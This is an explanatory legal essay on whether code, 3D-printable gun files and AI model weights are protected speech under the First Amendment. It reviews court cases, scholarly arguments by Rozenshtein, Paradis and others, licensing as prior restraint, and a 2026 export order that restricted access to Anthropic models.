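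CTRLPEW tried again with its *First Amended Complaint* (2026), in which it and four other plaintiffs sue California's attorney general and San Francisco's city attorney. According to AmmoLand's *CTRLPEW Expands Federal Lawsuit, Accuses California Of Policing 3D Gun Speech* (2026), they now describe the files as digital sculptures containing political satire. One design, the "Joshie Woshie 9", mocks Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania for his campaign against homemade guns. The plaintiffs also point out that a user must run the files through a program called a slicer and make many choices before a printer can produce anything.

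These details answer the Third Circuit's questions, but they may not help much. The satire, like the message of a padlock on a bridge, has little to do with how the object works. A state could accept that the First Amendment covers the satire and still defend, under intermediate scrutiny, a ban aimed at the printable gun. The slicer matters more, because it makes the files less like DeCSS, which needed only a click. How much more depends on whether the user's choices require understanding guns or only printer settings.

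### The petition to the Supreme Court

After the Third Circuit refused a rehearing in April, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation asked the Supreme Court on 10 August to take the case (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026). The respondent is Jennifer Davenport, New Jersey's attorney general. The petitioners asked the Court to decide whether the New Jersey court could keep the case after the Fifth Circuit had held the transfer unlawful. They also asked it to decide whether the First Amendment covers all code that communicates, or only code with further signs of expression.

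Defense Distributed asserts that the appeals courts are split over when to consider what code does. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit considered it after deciding that the First Amendment covered the code, when weighing the government's reasons for regulating. The Third Circuit considers it earlier, when deciding whether the First Amendment applies at all, and so may never reach those reasons. The disagreement is real, since Judge Krause openly rejected *Junger*'s reasoning.

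Defense Distributed is less convincing when it claims that other appeals courts form a consensus against the Third Circuit. It cites a 2022 opinion in *Green*, but nobody disputed First Amendment coverage in that appeal. It also cites *Corley*, where the court extended coverage to code that informs programmers but held that communication with a computer is never speech. The company argues that *Vartuli* fits its position because the line is "communication to human beings". But AVCO's customers were human beings who read words on a screen, and the *Vartuli* court still denied coverage.

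Defense Distributed also compares code to incitement and threats, which courts treat as speech even though both can do harm, and then ask when the government may punish them. But incitement works by persuading somebody, whereas a program can act without persuading anyone. The company's objection about timing is stronger. Under the Third Circuit's test, a plaintiff with an unfamiliar technology may need to put something like an expert's explanation in the complaint, before gathering any evidence. That could be a serious burden for some plaintiffs, though the objection is weaker coming from a company that knew its own files and turned down the chance to describe them.

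Defense Distributed calls the case ideal for settling the question. But the Supreme Court could adopt *Junger*'s rule without fixing the first gap Krause found, which is that the complaint does not identify which files New Jersey bans. *Junger* was about source code, and no court in this case has decided whether a gun design file is similar enough for the same rule to apply.

New Jersey at first waived its right to respond. The justices were due to discuss the petition in October, but on 24 September the Court asked the state for a response, which suggests that at least one justice wanted to hear the state's side. New Jersey filed its brief opposing review on 25 November. As of 2 December 2026, the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), No. 26-184, listed no decision on whether to take the case.

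## Is publishing model weights speech or conduct?

In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, asked for comments on the risks and benefits of open-weight models. In a joint reply led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, civil-society groups and academics warned that export controls on publishing weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". They relied on the cases about source code. Rozenshtein wrote his article to argue that those cases don't extend to weights.

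### Rozenshtein's argument

People can learn about a model from its published weights, but Rozenshtein doesn't consider that a reason to treat them as speech, because people can learn just as much about a padlock, Kerr's example, from the padlock itself. He asks how weights are used and what form they take, the same two questions he asks about other code.

People mostly download weights so that a computer can perform inference, which means applying the model to an input to get an output. As for form, Rozenshtein prints the Python source code for a toy model next to a list of its weights. Anyone with basic Python can follow the code, but even an expert can't say what the numbers mean. The example is a little unfair, because the model hadn't been trained and its weights contained nothing to understand. Still, trained weights look no clearer, and a real model has billions of them.

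Rozenshtein concludes that weights fall "comfortably on the non-speech side of the line". He sometimes says they function "solely" as instructions to machines and sometimes says "primarily". "Solely" is too strong, since researchers also study weights, but "primarily" is enough for his argument.

Rozenshtein also compares weights to object code and says that courts have avoided repeating Judge Patel's view that object code is speech. He overlooks *Corley*, which treated object code as speech because experienced programmers could read it. The comparison therefore supports his argument only if nobody can read weights.

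Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. The first protects users. The government couldn't ban the sale of a video game, even if the game's object code isn't speech, because people have a right to play it. A restriction on weights might violate users' rights in the same way if it kept them from using a model. Rozenshtein thinks this will seldom matter, because most people use models over the Internet and don't need the weights. But someone who has to modify the model or keep confidential records on her own machine does need them.

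The second exception covers someone who publishes weights to protest AI regulation, much as the defendant in *O'Brien* burned his draft card in protest. The First Amendment would then apply, but Rozenshtein expects the government to win under intermediate scrutiny if its reason for the restriction is unrelated to the protest.

### Who agrees with him?

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach the same conclusion about weights. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, because engineers write, read and discuss them, but nobody discusses a model parameter by parameter. They also say the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code in *Bernstein*, but the panel did not rule on object code, so the withdrawn opinion supports them less than they suggest.

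Trevino and Nikolich (2026) argue in *Securing the Weights* that weights are "predominantly functional" and that sharing them is conduct. They add that security researchers treat weights as valuable assets that someone may want to steal. This is a good reason to guard weights, but it has little to do with whether they are speech, since a publisher might also lock up the manuscript of an unpublished novel, which is speech.

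Rozenshtein's later work is more cautious. In *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma write that the First Amendment "may constrain" laws against publishing source code, datasets or weights, and that it is unclear how far the amendment protects machine-readable components. They cite his 2024 piece as one side of an open debate. They don't withdraw his earlier argument, but they do tell lawmakers not to count on courts accepting it.

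### Are weights data?

Someone might object to Rozenshtein's view on the grounds that weights are scientific data. Hardly anyone can read raw seismograph output either, but a ban on publishing earthquake records would raise an obvious First Amendment problem. Rozenshtein replies that people use weights mainly to make a computer do something, rather than as a description of the world.

Both descriptions are partly right, as a small example shows. Suppose a program scores film reviews by multiplying the number of times "good" appears by 2 and the number of times "dull" appears by −3, then adding the results. The numbers 2 and −3 are its weights. A review that uses "good" twice and "dull" once scores 1. If you change −3 to 3, "dull" raises the score instead of lowering it, and the same review scores 7.

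The weights here are data, because the program's instructions are to count, multiply and add. But the weights also determine what the program does, so calling them data doesn't show that they are harmless or passive.

Post's test gives a better answer than labeling publication either speech or conduct. If researchers publish weights with a paper so that others can check its findings, a ban would interfere with scientific publication, as a ban on publishing earthquake records would. The case for First Amendment coverage is much weaker when a company downloads the same file to run its customer-service chatbot. The test is hard to apply to a public download page because the page serves both uses.

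### Can researchers read them?

In the film-review program, anyone can see what each weight means. In a large language model, a model trained on text to produce text, a single weight usually means nothing without the others. But researchers have begun to work out what happens inside such models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the model and found an internal step that represented Texas. When they replaced that step with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

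This weakens the claim that nobody can understand a model, but it doesn't show that people can read weights as they read source code. The researchers ran the model on particular sentences and watched what it did, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These results are consistent with Rozenshtein's 2024 statement that understanding a model takes either running it or "sophisticated computational analysis".

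Even if researchers learned to understand weights completely, weights wouldn't be speech under Tien's theory, because nobody chooses a weight's value in order to be understood. *Corley* is more favourable to treating weights as speech. The court asked whether a person could understand the information in a program, so better research could bring weights within its reasoning.

### A model built from speech

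Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, makes the most developed reply to Rozenshtein in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He limits his claim to language models and assumes that a model of protein folding or the board game Go gets whatever protection scientific data gets.

Paradis first separates an AI system's algorithms from its weights. Algorithms are instructions, and he accepts that courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to laws against distributing instructions. But he treats a language model's weights as data that represent a body of speech. People decide which speech goes into that body and how much each part counts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a "curated compilation" of other people's speech is expressive, even when algorithms do the curating. Paradis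 sees no principled reason to treat the curation of training data differently.

Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield argued in a joint article that weights are almost never anyone's expression, because humans neither write them nor can read them. Paradis answers that nobody can read the etchings on a CD or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable either, yet both can carry speech. He is right that illegibility alone can't be enough to deny First Amendment coverage.

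The comparison with a CD is weaker for a model's output. A CD player plays the songs the record company put on the disc, but a language model produces different text for each prompt, and much of that text appears nowhere in the training data. Paradis admits that language models abstract from their material far more than ordinary compression does, but says it is unclear why this should matter. It matters because the First Amendment covers the CD because of the particular songs on it, and the publisher of a weights file hasn't chosen an equivalent set of messages to send.

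The *NetChoice* comparison has a similar gap. Social-media users see the posts that the company has selected, but people who download weights don't receive the training documents. Nobel and colleagues note, however, that users can sometimes extract near-copies of those documents.

Paradis has a better case when a law targets the viewpoint of a model's output. He observes that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC, and that China reviews training data to make models conform to official ideology. If an American law banned publishing models with a particular political slant, it would restrict weights because of the ideas they help express. A court should apply the First Amendment to that law even if it thinks weights are usually functional.

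But it doesn't follow that every law about language-model weights would face strict scrutiny. A rule covering every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would apply regardless of the opinions in a model's output, so a court could apply intermediate scrutiny, as it would to a limit on loudspeaker volume. Paradis would let governments regulate algorithms more freely, but that may not help them much because, as Nobel and colleagues explain, an AI system's behaviour depends largely on its weights. A law that controlled only the surrounding code could miss the source of the danger.

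### Editorial choices and the right to receive outputs

Some arguments that seem to protect weights are about outputs, the text or images a model produces. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects outputs for two reasons. The first is that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The second is that AI companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data, set goals for a model's behaviour and design its safeguards.

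Salib takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, arguing that no person with First Amendment rights is communicating when a model produces text. *Lamont* is not a full answer to this argument, because the propaganda in that case had human authors, even if they were foreigners. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which a mother brought after her son's suicide, a federal judge in Florida also doubted that a chatbot's words were speech. The case later settled.

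Mark and Scher take a position between these two. They think courts will probably treat outputs as the speech of the person who uses the model, much as a painting is the painter's expression and not the brush's. They don't expect courts to give the model its own rights. This view fits a user who asks for help with a letter to a newspaper better than one whose model works alone for hours and sends messages the user never sees.

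The right to receive outputs helps a publisher of weights only when people can't get the outputs without the weights, as in Rozenshtein's video-game exception. The argument from editorial choices applies to both weights and outputs, because developers make many of those choices during training and the weights reflect them. This argument is stronger against some laws than others. If a state ordered developers to remove a political opinion from their models, it would override an editorial decision whether the order covered the weights or the outputs. A security rule that kept anyone from publishing weights of a certain capability would restrict distribution without telling developers what views a model should express.

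### Four tests applied to a weights file

The older tests can lead to different results because the courts that developed them did not have to consider model weights. The table applies each test to a weights file that a developer posts for anyone to download.

| Test | What it asks | Result for weights |
|---|---|---|
| *Junger* | Is this an expressive means of exchanging ideas about programming? | Covered on a literal reading, if a court extends the rule beyond source code. Kerr's padlock is an objection to that reading. |
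| *Bernstein* panel (withdrawn) | Do specialists write this for one another to read? | Probably not covered, since nobody writes or directly reads weights. |
| *Corley* | Does this convey information that a person can understand? | Uncertain, and dependent on expert evidence. If the file is covered, a law aimed at what the model does gets intermediate scrutiny. |
| Post | Would regulating this affect a medium for communicating ideas? | Stronger case for weights released as part of published research than for weights supplied to run a product. |

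In Ohio, where *Junger* still binds federal trial courts, a publisher could argue that the case's broad rule about source code should extend to model weights. In New Jersey, the Third Circuit's 2026 gun-file ruling would require the same publisher to explain what the weights communicate and to whom. A research group that released weights so others could reproduce an experiment might be able to explain this, but a company that advertised them only as a cheap way to run a chatbot probably could not.

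### What follows if the First Amendment covers weights

Mark and Scher consider a system in which a developer must show that a model is safe before releasing its weights, much as a drug company needs approval before selling a medicine. If weights are speech, this requirement is a prior restraint, but Mark and Scher distinguish it from an outright ban on publication.

Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a ban on publishing AI research as a classic prior restraint. The government would have to prove that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm, a standard it failed to meet when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971. A licensing system is an administrative prior restraint, which courts can uphold if it has adequate safeguards. Mark and Scher list clear standards for approval, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a rule that the government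 bears the burden of justifying a refusal. Courts don't require all of these for a content-neutral permit system, such as one that allocates space in a public park.

The distinction works less well for a licence that nobody can get. Nobel and colleagues point out that developers can't repair every copy of an open-weight model or enforce safeguards once people have downloaded it. If a licence requires either, the licensing system bans open release in practice, and a court might reasonably treat it as a ban. Requiring a licence only for sharing weights with foreigners could have the same effect, because websites that host models are open to the whole world and the export rules treat some disclosures to foreigners inside the United States as exports.

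The level of scrutiny would depend on how officials test a model. Testing whether it can copy itself to another computer looks content-neutral. Testing whether it will explain how to make a biological weapon requires officials to read what it writes, so Mark and Scher think a court might apply strict scrutiny. They still believe the government could win, and rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful dispute resolution.

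*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* gives less support for restricting the publication of model weights than some suggest. The law in that case covered support that people coordinated with a terrorist group, and the Court distinguished this from independent speech. Somebody who posts weights for everyone isn't coordinating with a terrorist who later downloads them. To restrict publication, the government would need evidence of the particular danger and evidence that a narrower rule wouldn't work.

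Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that courts will give AI models strong protection, even though they think weights probably fall outside the First Amendment. This advice is sensible because clear criteria and quick appeals are useful in a licensing law anyway, and including them from the start is less of a burden than having a court strike the law down.

### Controlling weights and controlling access

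In an export order on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two models whose weights nobody had published. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

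Someone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run and modify her own copy. A remote user gets answers to her prompts, but the weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that handing over weights probably counts as releasing technology under the export rules, but that answering a prompt probably doesn't. The government might reply that foreign companies can train their own models on the answers. The essay points out that people can also reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules don't treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

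In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have restricted exports of advanced models' weights but exempted open-weight models. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

The two kinds of control also raise different First Amendment questions. A control on publishing weights raises the question Rozenshtein and Paradis dispute, which is whether the file is speech. A control on remote access stops people from asking a model questions and reading its answers, so users could invoke a right to receive information even if weights aren't speech. The order also weakens Rozenshtein's point that most users can rely on the cloud, because these users lost access within hours. An order to Anthropic couldn't have disabled copies already running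 on people's own machines.

Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It wanted a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion also argued in its complaint that the model was "informational material", a category that Congress has exempted from some sanctions powers to protect the free flow of ideas. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers recount in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, and the court never ruled on the argument.
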